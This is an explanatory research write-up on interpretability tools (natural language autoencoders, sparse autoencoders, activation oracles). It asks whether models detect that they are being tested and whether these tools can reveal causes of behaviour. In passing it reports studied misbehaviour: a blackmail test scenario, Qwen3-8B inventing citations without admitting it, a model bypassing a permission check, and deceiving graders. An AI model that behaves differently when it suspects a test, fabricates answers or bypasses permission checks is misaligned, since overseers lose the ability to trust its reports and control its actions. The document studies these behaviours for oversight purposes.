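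**More realistic prompts.** For 11 evaluations, Claude rewrote the users' messages to look more like real ones and left the system prompts alone. For example, a multiple-choice question about a chemical spectrum became a casual message from someone who had just made the compound. The measure was equal or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise. Unlike steering, rewriting doesn't directly alter the activations that the NLA takes as input. But it also removed the exam format, so it changed the topic as well as the reason for suspicion. Varying how obviously a conversation about designing evaluations is itself a test would separate the two, because the topic would stay the same.

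The measure can be too low. In the blackmail test, it fell below the suspicion expressed in the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is not calibrated, so a score of 20% does not mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. The score depends on how many tokens they sample. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test, a sample of 50 would flag about 40% of transcripts, and a sample of 10 would flag about 10%. The measure is better for comparing conditions than for estimating how suspicious a model is.

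Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test lets it draw conclusions it had not drawn while replying, and that it might not answer honestly. They accept that a linear probe might do as well as an NLA.

The three manipulations make it likely that the activations contain information about whether the model is in a test, and that the NLA can report some of it. They do not show that Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle because it suspected a test. Showing that would require lowering the suspicion and checking whether the model chose differently.

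*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests a related belief where more is known. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks it could not complete, such as finding a citation with a broken tool, and kept the cases where it reliably made up an answer without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases like "mock license records", as if the model represented the content as fake. The judge flagged only about 1% of the transcripts in which the model had invented nothing. But results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

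### Steering with an edited description

Steering with edited NLA descriptions, as in the rhyme and reward experiments, tests whether a model uses what a description mentions. For a description $z$ and the model's own activation $h$, the calculation is

$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

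For the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", and steered only at the line break. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, Opus 4.6 no longer ended the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers. Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some lines came out garbled; one ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan.

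The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the vector might just make that word more likely. The reward experiment doesn't have this problem because the edit from "reward" to "penalty" does not mention odd numbers. The researchers averaged the vectors from five descriptions and repeated the procedure ten times, and every answer was still a number. The reward experiment is therefore better evidence that the model uses a representation of the reward. However, editing an unrelated claim in the same description would have been a stricter comparison than a random vector.

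The result is also fragile. How often Opus 4.6 gave an even number depended heavily on the size of the stated reward. Outside researchers would also struggle to repeat the experiment, because it appears not to replicate on the public interface.

### When two methods agree

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features generally supported the NLA's descriptions. This agreement is weaker evidence if the two methods make the same mistakes.

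Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model suspects a test in a given conversation. An NLA and a sparse autoencoder each report suspicion 60% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. After a report from one of them, the probability is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.40$$

If their errors are independent, both report suspicion 36% of the time when it is real and 1% of the time when it isn't, and the probability after two reports is

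$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.36}{0.1 \times 0.36 + 0.9 \times 0.01} = 0.80$$

Now suppose that both methods tend to respond to any text about tests. Once one has reported suspicion, the other does so 80% of the time if it is real and 70% of the time if it isn't. Both then report it in 48% of real cases and 7% of the others:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.48}{0.1 \times 0.48 + 0.9 \times 0.07} \approx 0.43$$

The second report has raised the probability only from 40% to 43%.

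The two methods are likely to share errors because both use the same kind of activation, and either can flag a belief when the conversation is only about that topic. Researchers could measure how often their errors coincide by running both on ordinary conversations about tests. If each gives a false alarm in 10% of conversations, independent errors would coincide in only 1%. Agreement is stronger evidence when the other source is of a different kind, like the faulty training data in the Russian case.

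### Predicting what an edit would change

A correct explanation of a model's behaviour should help predict what the model would do without the supposed cause. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle to test activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders on behaviour that nobody had planted. Its automated procedure, CHIVE, looks for surprising replies to mostly real user messages, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

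For example, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the output range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of the correct 2 to 11. After the investigating agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had evidently caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit to Gemma would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. True claims came from edits that changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that changed it by at most 15. A language model then estimated the probability that each claim was true, from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one tool. The table gives the AUROC for three models that made these estimates.

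| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. More tool calls, more tokens and better prompts did not change the result for Opus 4.8. The tools also did not help when Qwen3-8B was the target.

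The predictors used the tools, but the resulting gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In one case, Gemma chose the Twitch channel "xqc" when the user had named none. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of one, but Gemma had copied a default value from an unrelated tool in the prompt. In another case, an NLA correctly showed that Gemma gave a memorised explanation of a code fragment regardless of what surrounded it.

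The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The edit did matter for 479 claims, but the NLA output given to the predictor stated the causal link for only three of them. Karvonen and colleagues consider that activations may contain little information of this kind, or that the information may be there but current tools fail to report it. Their test excluded interventions because these would come close to running the experiment itself, so it is not evidence against steering or attribution graphs.

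Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the NLA contributed to its best-known discoveries. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five hypotheses each time. For the replies in Russian, Opus 4.1 included the correct cause in its first three guesses in 10 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 6 of 10. This weakens the claim that only an unprompted description could have suggested that cause. But the people who described the behaviours to the models already knew the causes, and an investigator would still have to work out which of the five guesses was correct.

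Training a model to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour worked better, with results close to those of Opus 4.8 reading the transcript. The accuracy of these predictions does not seem to depend on the model's access to its own internal state. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same examples of one model's behaviour, and that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did.

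Most of the behaviours in this test were simple mistakes or odd choices, and more elaborate ones, such as deceiving a grader, may leave clearer traces. But claims about beliefs often imply the same kind of prediction. Anthropic has reported that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check without that view. They regard causal claims from these tools as suggestive evidence and recommend testing them by changing the prompt or the activations. Researchers could, for example, state in the prompt that the bypass is forbidden. If the model still bypassed the check as often, its supposed belief that this was legitimate would not explain its behaviour.
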